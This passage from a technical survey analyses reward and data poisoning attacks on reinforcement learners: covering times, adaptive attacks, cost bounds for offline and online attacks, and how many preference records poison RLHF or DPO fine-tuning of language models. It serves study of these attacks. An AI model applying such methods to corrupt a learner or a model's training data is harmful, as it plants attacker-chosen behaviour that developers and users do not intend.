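The bound's usefulness depends on L, which can be very large for ε-greedy learners. The standard example is the "combination lock", which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes for episodes of H steps. The learner starts in a special state, and in each of the first H/2 steps only one action keeps it there. Any other action sends it away for the rest of the episode. Rewards come only in the second half, and only in the special state. If the table starts at 0, it stays at 0 until the learner happens to pick H/2 correct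 actions in a row. With two actions, ties broken at random and H = 40, this takes about a million episodes on average.

Random exploration does much less harm in a bandit, an environment with a single state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that ε-greedy exploration has regret of order T^(2/3) in a bandit, where the best possible is √T, but regret exponential in H in the combination lock. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) gives an upper bound on the covering time of ε-greedy learners that grows like (|A|/ε)^(m+1), where |A| is the number of actions, as one would expect if m particular actions must occur in succession by chance. It also notes that in some environments every policy has an exponential covering time. No attack on rewards can speed up learning in those environments, because the transitions cause the delay.

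A fixed attack could make the learner open the combination lock by adding a bonus to the reward for the correct action at every step. Such bonuses don't help when the target policy itself leads away from a state where the attacker wants to change the learner's behaviour.

### The chain environment

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a chain of five states in which the learner can step left or right. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and the rightmost state is a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy is to go right everywhere. The target policy is the same except in the leftmost state, where the attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall forever. The attacker has to reverse only one preference, but this is difficult because it is in the state that the learner visits least.

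Suppose the learner already prefers right in every state on the way, as both policies require. An ε-greedy learner with two actions then steps left only when it explores and randomly picks left, which happens with probability p = ε/2. The learner starts in the state next to the goal and returns there each time it reaches the goal.

Number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from this starting state leftwards, and write w(k) for the expected number of steps from state k until the learner first reaches state k + 1. From state 0 every step has probability p of success, so w(0) = 1/p. From any later state, a step in the wrong direction costs the learner the time to get back as well:

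w(k) = 1 + (1 − p) × [w(k − 1) + w(k)]

Solving for w(k) gives

w(k) = 1/p + ((1 − p)/p) × w(k − 1)

For ε = 0.1, p is 0.05, so each wait is 20 steps plus 19 times the previous wait. The total is the sum of the waits.

| Non-absorbing states | Expected steps for the last move left | Expected steps from the start to the left-most state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 400 | 420 |
| 4 | 7,620 | 8,040 |
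| 5 | 144,800 | 152,840 |

Zhang and colleagues' five-state chain has four non-absorbing states, so the learner needs about 8,000 steps to wander three places to the left. In general, for n non-absorbing states the expected number of steps is

(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)² × [((1 − p)/p)^(n−1) − 1] − (n − 1)/(1 − 2p)

Zhang and colleagues set up an equivalent recursion in their appendix, but their printed solution doesn't satisfy it. For two non-absorbing states, the printed formula gives about 1.2 steps, although the learner is waiting for an event with probability 1 in 20. Their conclusion that the covering time is exponential still holds, because each further state multiplies the time by about (1 − p)/p in both the printed formula and the correct one. With twelve non-absorbing states, the wait is about 140 trillion steps. The covering time is slightly longer, because the learner also has to try both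 actions once it arrives.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that non-adaptive attacks take exponential time, but they prove only an upper bound. When L is large, this bound of order L^5 is nearly useless, but a large upper bound doesn't show that every non-adaptive attack must be slow. In their experiments, the best non-adaptive attack they could find took exponentially longer as the chain grew. A proof would also have to rule out non-adaptive attacks that exploit the learner's starting table, for instance by making the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so that it explores more than ε alone would suggest.

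### Leading the learner to one state at a time

In the Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker leads the learner to the target states, where it has a preference about the learner's action, instead of waiting for the learner to reach them by chance. The attacker handles these states one at a time, starting with the one farthest from where episodes begin. It first makes the learner prefer the actions that lead to that state most quickly, then teaches it the target action there. The attacker then leads the learner to the next-farthest target state without changing what the learner has learned in the first.

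On the chain, the attacker first makes left look better than right in every state until the learner reaches the wall. There, it teaches the learner to keep walking into the wall. It then teaches the learner to go right in the second state from the left, and continues state by state back towards the goal. A fixed attack can't do this because it must give the same reward for a left move in a middle state before and after the learner has visited the wall.

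The order matters because, if the attacker began with the second state from the left, the learner would go right from there and could reach the left-most state only by a random step, which it never takes when ε = 0. Working from the far end inwards avoids this on the chain, because the shortest route to a nearer state doesn't pass through a farther one.

To change a preference, the attacker perturbs the reward just enough for a single update to put the actions in the desired order. If the learner takes an action that the attacker wants it to prefer, the perturbation is

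δ = (highest entry of any other action − the entry after an honest update + m)/α

where m is the lead the attacker wants and α is the learning rate. If the result is negative, no change is necessary. When the learner takes an unwanted action, the attacker lowers the reward in the same way. The false reward of 3 in the two-state environment was a correction of this kind, with a lead of 0.5 and α = 0.5: δ = (10 − 9 + 0.5)/0.5 = 3.

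### Theorem 5 and the number of target states

Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues states that if the per-step bound is large enough for every such correction,

expected off-target time ≤ k × |S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) × (|A|/ε)^k × D_ε

Here k is the number of target states, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and H the maximum length of an episode. For each pair of states, some policy gets an ε-greedy learner from one to the other in the fewest expected steps, and D_ε is the largest of these minimum expected times.

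The first term covers the time spent teaching the learner its routes. Teaching an action takes at most |A|/(1 − ε) visits on average, so at most |S||A|/(1 − ε) episodes include a state where the learner still prefers the wrong direction. Each of these episodes lasts at most H steps, and the attacker may need a new set of routes for each of the k target states.

The second term covers the time the learner takes to travel between states. In the worst case, a state that the attacker has already dealt with lies on the way to the next one, and its target action leads the wrong way. The learner then gets past that state only by exploring in the right direction, and it picks any given action at random with probability ε/|A|. Each such state can therefore multiply the travel time by |A|/ε, which produces the exponent k.

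Corollary 6 applies the theorem to grid worlds, where the learner moves between neighbouring cells. If episodes are no longer than order |S|, the bound is of order e^k × |S|² × |A|, because even a random walk gets from any cell to any other in order |S|² steps. Here e^k stands for (|A|/ε)^k, whose base can be much larger than e, such as 40 with four actions and ε = 0.1. If k is the natural logarithm of |S|, 40^k is about |S|^3.7, which is polynomial in |S|. If the attacker has a preference in every state, k equals |S| and the bound is exponential.

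On the chain, the attacker has a preference in every non-absorbing state. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, each additional state multiplies the bound by 20 and the covering time by 19. Theorem 5 therefore doesn't prove that the Fast Adaptive Attack is quicker than random wandering on Zhang and colleagues' example, although in their simulations it took about 30 steps, compared with 9,430 for the non-adaptive attack.

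The same factor makes the bound diverge as ε goes to 0, since a learner that never explores can't get past a state where its preferred action leads the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues explain that the bound holds for any order of target states and doesn't account for the attack starting with the farthest. On the chain, that order lets the learner reach each target state without exploring, so the attack works at ε = 0 and the bound diverges only because of how it was proved.

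### The larger per-step bound

Theorem 5 requires a per-step bound large enough that the attacker never has to truncate a correction. Zhang and colleagues call this threshold Δ4 but give no formula for it. They found by simulation that Δ4 is 1 on the five-state chain, more than seven times Δ3, which is 0.132.

The corrections depend on the learning rate and on the table's values when the attacker makes them, so a formula in terms of only γ and the suboptimality gap, like the one for Δ3, isn't possible. In the two-state example, lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 would raise the perturbation from 3 to 150. The non-adaptive attack avoids this by using many small changes in the same direction instead of reversing a preference in one update.

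If the learning rate falls with time, as the proof of Theorem 1 requires, a state that the learner first reaches late needs an even larger correction. It may then be impossible to choose a Δ in advance that suffices in every run. This problem is smaller if the learning rate is constant.

### A tighter bound for attackers without a size limit

*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) removed the factor (|A|/ε)^k by choosing the order of states more carefully and using that order in the proof. The paper describes a teacher, but its results also apply to an attacker because the target policy need not be the best one. The weakest teacher it considers controls only the rewards, can set them to any number and sees the learner's Q-table.

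Their algorithm draws a tree of shortest routes from the starting state and finishes everything beyond a state before teaching the target action there. The routes to the remaining states then never pass through a finished one. The attacker can also reuse most of each route for the next state, so it has to teach each link in the tree only once. The expected number of steps is at most of order

|S||A|H × (1/(q × p_min))^d

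where q is the probability that the learner takes its preferred action, p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and d is the number of moves on the shortest route to the most remote state. On a chain with twelve non-absorbing states and ε = 0.1, q is 0.95, p_min is 1 and d is 11, so the last factor is only 1.76. With the constants from their proof, the bound comes to about 44 episodes, compared with the 140 trillion steps that the learner would need to wander to the far end.

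Zhang, Bharti and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is the same except that |S| − d replaces |S|. The proof uses an environment shaped like a peacock, with a neck of d states in a row and a fan of tail states at the end. Any wrong action on the neck wastes the rest of the episode, and the learner has to walk the whole neck each time the attacker wants to teach it something in the tail. No attack that changes only rewards can avoid this, however large or adaptive its perturbations.

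Exploration makes this attack slower. In a deterministic environment with d = 20, the last factor in the bound is 1 for a learner that never explores. With two actions, it is 2.8 at ε = 0.1 and about 315 at ε = 0.5, because each random action may take the learner off the attacker's planned route. By contrast, a fixed attack that relies on the learner's random actions takes less time when the learner explores more.

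Zhang, Bharti and colleagues assume that one reward can move an action to the top or bottom of the ranking, so these results don't provide a fast attack for an attacker with a modest per-step bound. They leave open what happens when the attacker needs several visits to move an action that far, for example because rewards must stay between 0 and 1. They also prove that computing the fastest attack for a given environment is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

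### Off-target actions that never stop

Constant exploration also has a cost for the attacker. As in the two-state environment, total contamination grows linearly with time if the attacker has to respond to the learner's random actions. On the chain with four non-absorbing states, raising ε shortens the wait for the left-most state but produces more random deviations from the learner's policy:

| ε | Expected steps to the left-most state | Steps against the learner's own policy, per 1,000 |
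|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000,400 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 8,040 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 250 |

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much an attacker has to change rewards in response to random actions when the learner estimates each action's value by its average reward. The attacker lowers the rewards of non-target actions just enough to keep each one's average below the target action's. After trying each action once, the learner then takes non-target actions only when it explores. The total change to rewards is at most roughly the sum of the gaps in average reward between the target and the other actions, multiplied by the number of times the learner explores each action.

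Suppose a recommender has ten products and ε is 0.1. In a million steps it shows each of the nine non-target products about 10,000 times. If one of them has a true average reward 0.2 higher than the target product's, the attacker has to subtract about 0.2 each time the recommender shows it, or about 2,000 over the run, to keep its average from exceeding the target's. Raising the target product's reward instead would require a larger total change, since the recommender shows the target in 91% of steps.

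An attacker needs much less contamination to control a learner whose exploration fades. Jun and colleagues show that if the exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/t, total contamination grows only like log T. With ten products and an exploration rate of 10/t after the first ten steps, the recommender explores each product about 12 times in a million steps.

But in an environment with many states, the same schedule can prevent a fixed attack from working at all. To move two places left on the chain, a learner that prefers right needs at least two random steps close together. With an exploration rate proportional to 1/t, the probability that this happens around step t falls like 1/t², and these probabilities have a finite sum over an endless run. The learner may therefore stop visiting the far states before the attacker has changed its preferences there, and the convergence results behind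 Δ3 no longer apply. The attacker has to lead the learner to those states early, while the learner still explores or its preferences are still easy to change.

The linear growth can also be very slow where the target states are hard to reach. In the chain with four non-absorbing states and ε = 0.1, the honest rewards already favour the target action everywhere except at the wall. An attacker who lowers only the reward for leaving the wall has to act about once every 7,640 steps, because the learner returns there so rarely. In this case, the state that takes longest to teach needs the fewest interventions to keep under control.

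Learners with deliberate exploration avoid much of this trade-off. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* analyses a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried. The bonus draws the learner towards unfamiliar states and shrinks with every try, and the regret grows like √T and only polynomially in H. Low regret limits how often such a learner takes actions that are clearly inferior under the poisoned rewards, which in turn limits the attacker's total contamination. But low regret alone doesn't ensure that the learner adopts the attacker's policy in states it hardly ever reaches. On the chain, for example, a no-regret learner that starts next to the goal loses almost nothing by preferring the wrong action at the wall.

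## Bounds on the cost of changing a reward function once

A learner that plans from a finished reward function or a stored data set doesn't explore, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for it to visit any state. If the attacker can set rewards to any number, changing them once is enough to make the learner adopt any deterministic target policy, and the only remaining question is how large the change must be.

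Ma and colleagues prove this with a table of Q-values that assigns m to every target action and 0 to every other action. Every table belongs to exactly one reward function, and the one for this table gives a reward of (1 − γ)m for each target action and −γm for each of the others. In the two-state environment, with γ = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the reward would be 0.05 for moving and −0.45 for staying. Moving forever then has a value of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, and staying once before moving forever has a value of −0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Neither reward depends on the transition probabilities, so an attacker who doesn't care about cost needn't know them.

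The proof assumes a learner that accepts any reward function. Ma and colleagues also study the linear quadratic regulator, a controller for systems such as vehicles. This controller fits a quadratic formula to the recorded rewards, so the attacker can make it adopt only policies that are best for some quadratic formula, no matter how much the attacker changes the data.

### The price when the learner plans from stored data

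The batch learner estimates the reward for each pair of state and action by averaging the stored rewards for that pair, so the data set must contain every pair at least once. Let N be the number of records and n_min the number for the pair with the fewest. For any target policy other than the optimal one, let G be its largest suboptimality gap plus the margin m. The cheapest attack then satisfies

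(1 − γ)/2 × G × n_min^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ (1 + γ)/2 × G × N^(1/p)

The attacker's cost is the sum of the absolute changes when p is 1, their Euclidean norm when p is 2, and the largest single absolute change when p is infinity. When p is infinity, both powers equal 1, so the size of the data set doesn't matter.

The factors (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 come from the arguments for the per-step thresholds Δ2 and Δ3, with G in place of the gap. The upper bound allows for changing all N records by (1 + γ) × G/2.

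For the lower bound, the average reward of at least one pair has to change by (1 − γ) × G/2. Ma and colleagues show that no way of changing an average has a lower cost than shifting every record in it by the same amount. With n records, that cost is (1 − γ) × G/2 × n^(1/p).

They also compute the exact optimum for the two-state environment, with one record per pair, m = 1 and the Euclidean norm. G is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The optimal attack swaps the rewards for staying and moving, which changes four records by 1 each, at a cost of 2.

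The bounds are much further apart when the data are uneven. Suppose the records come from a learner that nearly always stayed, with 990 records of staying and 10 of moving in each state. The bounds on the sum of the changes are then 1 and 3,800. The true minimum is 40, because the attacker can add 2 to each of the 20 rewards for moving and leave the rest alone. Promoting an action that seldom occurs in the data takes only a small total change, and neither bound reflects this.

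### Comparing the target policy with its neighbours

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) scores each policy as a whole, by its average reward per step over an endless run. The extended version by Rakhsha and colleagues adds discounted rewards. Both versions require the target policy to outscore every other policy by at least m, and every policy to spend a positive share of its steps in every state.

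With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10^30 other policies. The attacker only has to compare the target policy with 100 of them, its *neighbours*, which differ from it in a single state. The proof has two steps:

1. If the target policy outscores all its neighbours, its action has the highest Q-value in every state, so no other policy is as good.
2. Take a policy that differs from the target in three states. Because it is worse than the target, there is at least one of those states where switching to the target action improves it. After the switch it differs in two states, and after another such switch in one, which makes it a neighbour. Its score never fell on the way, and the neighbour is at least m below the target. The original policy must therefore be at least m below the target too.

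The price depends on a quantity χ. For a state s and a non-target action a, let the neighbour be the policy that takes a in s and follows the target policy elsewhere. Then

χ(s, a) = (neighbour's score − target's score + m) / share of steps the neighbour spends in s

If this is negative, χ is 0. It is also 0 for target actions.

χ is the amount by which the attacker must lower the reward for a in s if it changes nothing else that affects this comparison. Lowering that reward by x lowers the neighbour's score by x times the share of steps it spends in s. It leaves the scores of the target policy and of all other neighbours unchanged, since none of them takes a in s. The attacker can therefore lower every reward by its own χ without one change disturbing another. This is the cheapest attack that protects target actions, and it provides the upper bound in the result for average reward:

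c/2 × largest χ ≤ cost ≤ p-norm of all the χ values

Here c is the overlap coefficient, the smallest overlap between any two state-action pairs. The overlap between two pairs is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of reaching that state. The coefficient is 1 if the next state never depends on the current state or action, and 0 if two pairs have no next state in common.

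In this bound, c takes the place of 1 − γ in Ma and colleagues' bound. With discounting, the effect of a reward change fades because later rewards count for less, whereas here it fades because runs that begin with different actions tend to reach the same states, where they earn the same rewards. As a result, changing rewards by at most x can shift the difference between two Q-values by at most 2x/c. A successful attack has to shift one such difference by the largest χ.

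For discounted rewards, a lemma in the extended version replaces c with 1 − γ + γc. This corrects much of the imprecision in Δ2. In the one-state environment with the actions *good* and *bad*, both actions lead to the same state, so c is 1 and the factor is 1/2. The lower bound is then 0.25, the exact minimum, whereas Δ2 was 0.025. At the fork, the branches share no next state, so c is 0 and the factor is still (1 − γ)/2, which was already exact there. The theorem in the extended version is slightly looser than the lemma because it also covers attacks on transitions.

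Because c is a minimum over all pairs, a single pair from unrelated parts of a large environment can reduce it to 0. It is also 0 in any deterministic environment where the learner can reach more than one state. When c is 0, the lower bound for average reward is also 0, even if the attack's cost is high.

### Why rarely visited states cost more

Dividing the difference in score by the share of steps gives a difference in Q-values, calculated as if the learner followed the target policy afterwards. For a non-target action, χ is therefore

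the Q-value of a − the Q-value of the target action + m / (share of steps in s)

again with 0 as the minimum. If the neighbour spends one step in 100 in state s, the last term is 100m. For average reward, 1 divided by the share is the expected number of steps until the neighbour returns to s. To lead by m per step on average, the target action has to gain enough on each visit to cover all the steps in between. Rarity raises the price only through this margin. Ma and colleagues require a lead of m in Q-values instead, so their bounds don't have this effect.

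The online shop makes a small numerical case. Suppose 95% of its visitors are regulars and 5% are newcomers, whatever the recommender shows. Both groups click on a rival's product with probability 0.5 and on the seller's with probability 0.3. The seller wants the recommender to show his product to everyone, with a lead of m = 0.01 clicks per visitor. For regulars, χ is 0.2 + 0.01/0.95 = 0.21. For newcomers it is 0.2 + 0.01/0.05 = 0.4, nearly twice as much for the same difference in clicks. Since c is 1, the bounds are:

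| Measure of cost | Lower bound | True minimum | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Sum of changes | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

For each group, the seller has to change the difference between the two rewards by χ. To minimize the largest change, he raises one reward by χ/2 and lowers the other by χ/2, which achieves the lower bound. If he instead minimizes the total size of the changes, splitting χ between the two rewards doesn't reduce the total, and the upper bound is exact.

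The bounds are less precise when actions affect the next state. Suppose each action in the two-state environment leads to the intended state with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1, so c = 0.2. Without discounting and with m = 0.09, χ is 1.1 for staying in either state. The bounds on the largest change are 0.11 and 1.1, while the true minimum is 0.55.

### Paying per altered record

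An attack's cost may be the number of records it alters, regardless of how much each one changes. If stored rewards can take any value, this cost does not depend on the suboptimality gap, because the learner averages the rewards for each pair and altering one record can shift the average by any amount. Suppose the two-state data contain 100 records for each pair and m is 1. Changing one reward for staying from 1 to −199 in each state lowers both averages by 2, which is enough. In general, the attacker needs to alter at most one record for each state and non-target action.

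A reward of −199 would be easy to spot. If every stored reward must be 0 or 1, each altered record moves an average by only 0.01. Even for m = 0.1, the attacker has to alter 110 of the 200 records in each state. A larger gap would again require altering more records.

### Adding preference records

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) count the records that an attacker must add to a preference data set. Developers use such data to fine-tune language models. Each record contains two courses of action, such as two answers to a prompt, and a label for the preferred one. The attacker can't put an extreme number into a record because the label doesn't show how much better the preferred option is.

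The attacker knows the environment and the learner but cannot remove or relabel existing records. It can also find a pair of options whose numerical features differ in any way it chooses, which is a strong assumption for real text.

In reward-model learning, the learner infers a reward function from the labels and then computes a policy from it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner fits the weights w to the labels, with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w to keep the weights small. The attacker chooses weights that lead to the target policy and adds copies of one record until those weights are the learner's best fit.

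Each copy pulls the weights towards w with a strength of x/(1 + e^x), where x is the difference in reward between the two options under w. A larger difference gives the record more leverage, but the more the learner already agrees with a label, the less it learns from it. The pull is strongest at x = 1.28, where it is 0.278. On the same scale, the penalty pulls back with a strength of λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If there are no other data, the attack therefore takes

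λ‖w‖² / 0.278 records, rounded up.

With λ = 1 and ‖w‖ = 5, that is 90 records.

If the learner picks the best policy for the inferred rewards, only the order of those rewards matters, so the attacker can choose tiny weights and needs only one record. In practice, developers usually penalise the learner, with strength β, for departing from a reference policy such as the model before fine-tuning. Nika and colleagues cover this case for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a normalising term. The weights must then be large enough to overcome the penalty, so the number of records needed grows with β and with the distance between the target and reference policies.

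If the data set already contains n records, the upper bound with a reference policy becomes

(λ‖w‖² + 2n‖w‖/(1 − γ)²) / 0.278

The number of records an attacker must add grows in proportion to n, the number of existing records. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, no reference policy, and 1,000 records that prefer the first answer. To reverse the preference, the attacker must add 1,001 records with the opposite label. An attacker who could relabel existing records would need to change only 501, because each change takes one record from the first answer's count and adds it to the second's.

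The proof for existing data has a gap. The features in each added pair differ only in the direction of w, so the added records cannot cancel the existing records' effect on the learner in other directions. The attacker could instead choose pairs whose feature differences directly oppose the combined effect of the existing records and the penalty. The formula for the number of records would stay the same, but the features might have to differ more than they do in any real pair of options.

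Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward function and fits the policy's parameters to the labels. Nika and colleagues' results for DPO cover only single-step decisions, such as choosing an answer to a prompt. Let d be the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, and τ the distance from the target within which the learner must end up. Without existing data, the number of records is

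2 × [λ(d − τ)² / (2 × 0.278), rounded up]

This formula is both an upper and a lower bound, but the lower bound requires a larger τ, so the two differ slightly. With λ = 1, d = 10 and a negligible τ, the formula gives 360 records.

If there are n existing records, the lower bound for DPO falls by n, because it allows for the possibility that all of them already help the attacker. With 1,000 existing records, the lower bound in this example is negative and therefore uninformative. The upper bound grows with n.

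Nika and colleagues compare the lower bound for DPO with the upper bound for reward-model learning, and conclude that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target policy moves away from the reference policy. But for single-step decisions, if both learners use the same features and there are no existing data, ‖w‖ equals βd. Poisoning then takes about λβ²d²/0.278 records for reward-model learning and λd²/0.278 for DPO, so DPO takes about 1/β² times as many at any distance. This factor arises because λ penalises the reward weights in reward-model learning and the policy parameters in DPO. If the reward-model learner used λ/β² instead of λ, both methods would produce the same policy from the same data, and poisoning them would take the same number of records.

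## Upper bounds on total cost against learners with sublinear regret

An attacker who poisons a learner's rewards during training has to repeat each change whenever the learner takes the affected action, so total contamination depends on how often the learner takes those actions. If the learner has sublinear regret, an attacker who changes only the rewards of non-target actions can keep total contamination sublinear too, and more efficient learners require less of it.

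### From regret to total contamination

The attacker lowers the rewards of non-target actions until the target action's Q-value in every state is at least m higher than any other action's. These Q-values are calculated with the poisoned rewards, assuming the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The target policy is then the best policy for the rewards the learner sees, so any departure from it adds to the learner's regret.

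To see how much each departure adds, imagine that the learner hands control to the target policy after h steps of an episode. If h is 0, the target policy runs the whole episode, and if h is H, the learner does. The regret of the episode is the difference in expected reward between these two cases. Increasing h one step at a time splits it into H parts. Handing over one step later makes no difference if the learner takes the target action at that step. If it takes another action, it loses the target action's lead, which is at least m. Over T episodes with total regret R(T), this gives

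m × expected number of off-target actions ≤ R(T)

The attacker pays only for off-target actions. If no single change exceeds B, then

expected total contamination ≤ B × R(T)/m

Suppose m is 0.1 and R(T) is 10√T, which is 10,000 after a million episodes. The learner then takes at most 100,000 off-target actions on average, which is 1% of all steps if each episode has ten steps. If each change is at most 0.6, total contamination is at most 60,000. After 100 million episodes, the limit on off-target actions is a million, or 0.1% of all steps, and the limit on total contamination is 600,000.

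Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, use the same argument for an attacker who replaces the learner's actions instead of changing its rewards. Their bound also covers runs in which the learner deviates more often than it does on average. The extra term this requires grows only like the square root of R(T), so it matters less in longer runs.

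The argument fails if the attacker also changes the rewards of target actions. In the example with ten million steps, adding 0.01 to the reward of each target action would add about 99,000 to the total cost, which is more than the limit of 60,000. Rangi and colleagues call leaving these rewards unchanged crucial for a sublinear cost, and Rakhsha and colleagues left them unchanged for the same reason in their 2020 paper. The reason applies only to states that the learner keeps visiting under the target policy, which is every state in the environments that Rakhsha and colleagues consider.

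### Small changes or a small total

If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, each change to the other rewards must be larger. In the one-state environment, where *good* gives a reward of 1, *bad* gives 0.5 and the target is *bad*, this restriction raises the smallest per-step bound that allows the attack to succeed from just over 0.25 to just over 0.5.

For a margin of m = 0.1, the changes to the two rewards must add up to 0.6. The table shows the total contamination for four ways of splitting the 0.6 between the rewards. Each step is one episode, regret is again 10√T, and the learner deviates as often as the bound allows.

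| Added to *bad* | Subtracted from *good* | Largest change | Total after 1 million steps | Total after 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300,000 | 30,000,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 220,000 | 20,200,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 140,000 | 10,400,000 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60,000 | 600,000 |

The attack in the last row costs less than the even split once the learner takes *good* in fewer than half of its steps. If an alarm limits each change to less than 0.5, attacks are still possible, but any fixed attack has to raise the reward for *bad*, so its total cost grows in proportion to time and the sublinear bound no longer holds.

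An attacker who can make larger changes may want a larger margin. The change to *good* is 0.5 + m, so total contamination is at most R(T) × (0.5 + m)/m. Raising m from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers this bound from 60,000 to 20,000, because the learner can choose *good* fewer times within the same regret bound when each choice adds more regret. At m = 0.5 the attacker reports a reward of 0 for *good*. Larger margins make the reported rewards for *good* negative, and R(T) may grow because many regret guarantees depend on the range of the rewards.

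### Bounds for an attacker who knows the environment

The 2020 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues applies this argument to two kinds of learner in environments that never end. T now counts single steps, and the *average mismatch* is the share of steps in which the learner takes an off-target action. For learners that maximise average reward per step,

expected average mismatch ≤ μ/(m × T) × (R(T) + 2V)

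Here m is the margin by which the target policy's score exceeds every other policy's, as in the offline bounds. μ is the largest share of steps that any neighbour of the target policy spends in the state where the two differ. If a neighbour visits that state in only a tenth of its steps, each deviation there must reduce reward by 10m to lower the neighbour's score by m, so the learner can make fewer of them for the same regret. V is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, measured relative to the average reward. The term 2V, which does not grow with time, is needed because a favourable starting state can bring extra reward that offsets some of the learner's losses.

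The expected average cost per step is at most this bound multiplied by the largest change to any reward. In the online shop, where 95% of visitors are regulars and 5% are newcomers, the seller had to lower the reward for the rival's product by 0.21 for regulars and 0.4 for newcomers to get a margin of 0.01. The seller can do this by deleting 42% of the regulars' clicks on that product and 80% of the newcomers'. Both groups click on the seller's own product equally often, so V is 0, and μ is 0.95. If the recommender's regret is 1,000 over a million visitors, then on average it shows the wrong product at most 95,000 times and the seller deletes at most 38,000 clicks.

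The true limit in this example is 20,000 clicks. The recommender loses about 0.0105 when it shows the rival's product to a regular and 0.2 when it shows it to a newcomer. With a regret of 1,000, it can make up to 95,000 mistakes with regulars or 5,000 with newcomers. The general bound combines the number of mistakes for regulars with the larger change for newcomers.

For learners that discount future rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues replace regret with a count of the steps in which the learner takes an action that no nearly best policy would take. A policy is nearly best if its score is within m of the best score. After the attack, only the target policy is nearly best, so this count equals the number of off-target steps. Dividing the count by T gives the average mismatch, and multiplying that by the largest change gives the bound on average cost.

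This second result gives a sublinear total cost only if the count grows more slowly than T, which it does not for Q-learning with a constant exploration rate.

### One learner in an unknown environment

Theorem 3 of Rangi and colleagues gives an upper bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for an attacker who starts without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities. At the start, the attacker knows only an interval that contains every average reward and how much individual rewards vary by chance. It can report any number as a reward, however low.

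The attacker keeps a running average of the honest rewards for each action in each state, with a confidence interval around it. When the learner takes the target action, the attacker leaves the reward alone. When the learner takes another action at step h of an episode, the attacker replaces the reward with

lower limit for the target action − m − (H − h) × (highest upper limit − lowest lower limit)

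The last term compensates for not knowing the transitions. It covers the worst case, in which the target action is followed by the lowest possible rewards for the rest of the episode and the learner's action by the highest. If the target action is still better by m in that case, it is better by at least m in the real environment.

This makes the changes much larger. Suppose average rewards range from 0 to 1 and the target action's is 0.5, m is 0.1, and an episode has ten steps. Even with exact estimates, the attacker reports 0.5 − 0.1 − 9 × 1 = −8.6 for an off-target action in the first step. If it knew that both actions led to the same next state, it could report 0.4.

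Early in the run, the confidence intervals lower the reports further. With ten states, five actions, a million episodes and a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval after one observation extends about 4.6 in each direction. The formula uses the highest and lowest limits over the whole environment, so a single state-action pair with one observation is enough to make the range between them about 9.1 instead of 1. In the first step of an episode, this raises the last term of the formula from 9 to about 82. Once the learner has observed every pair 10,000 times, the intervals extend less than 0.05 in each direction. Until then, one rarely tried pair can keep the changes large in every state.

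Despite this, total contamination remains close to √T. The attacker changes at most about R(T)/m rewards, and each change is at most of order H × √(log T) if m is fixed. Rangi and colleagues also give an attack that requires knowing the environment, and the black-box bound exceeds the bound for that attack by a factor of only about √(log T). Not knowing the environment is therefore a small disadvantage if the attacker cares only about how the total grows with T.

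### Many learners in an unknown environment

U2, a 2021 attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, estimates the transitions as well as the rewards. It targets L learners that train one after another for T steps each. For the first few learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a random 0 or 1, each equally likely, and records the original rewards and next states.

The coin flips make all actions equally good, so an efficient learner has to explore. If it rarely tried some action, it could not distinguish this environment from one in which that action gave slightly more reward, and it would risk choosing a bad policy in one of the two. Rakhsha and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on how often the learner tries each action, provided the learner can reliably find a policy close enough to the best.

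After each learner, the attacker checks whether its data are precise enough. If they are, it calculates how far it would have to lower each non-target reward for each environment compatible with the data. It then applies the largest of these reductions to all the remaining learners. Lowering the reward of a non-target action more than necessary is safe because it never makes the target policy worse relative to other policies.

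Rangi and colleagues convert the average cost of this attack into a total for order-optimal learners, which is of order

T log L + L√T

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the cost of attacking the remaining learners. The first comes from the coin flips, which change rewards throughout the T steps of each exploring learner. The number of exploring learners grows like log L because the attacker's estimates must be reliable enough for more checks when there are more learners.

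Suppose honest rewards are also 0 or 1, so a coin flip changes them by 0.5 on average, and the attack uses 20 of 1,000 learners for exploration. If each learner trains for a million steps, the coin flips add 10 million to the total cost, and the other 980 learners add about 59 million, at 60,000 each. If each trains for 100 million steps, the coin flips add a billion and the other learners add 588 million. The average cost over all learners still becomes small when both L and T are large, but the attack can't achieve a sublinear total cost against a single learner.

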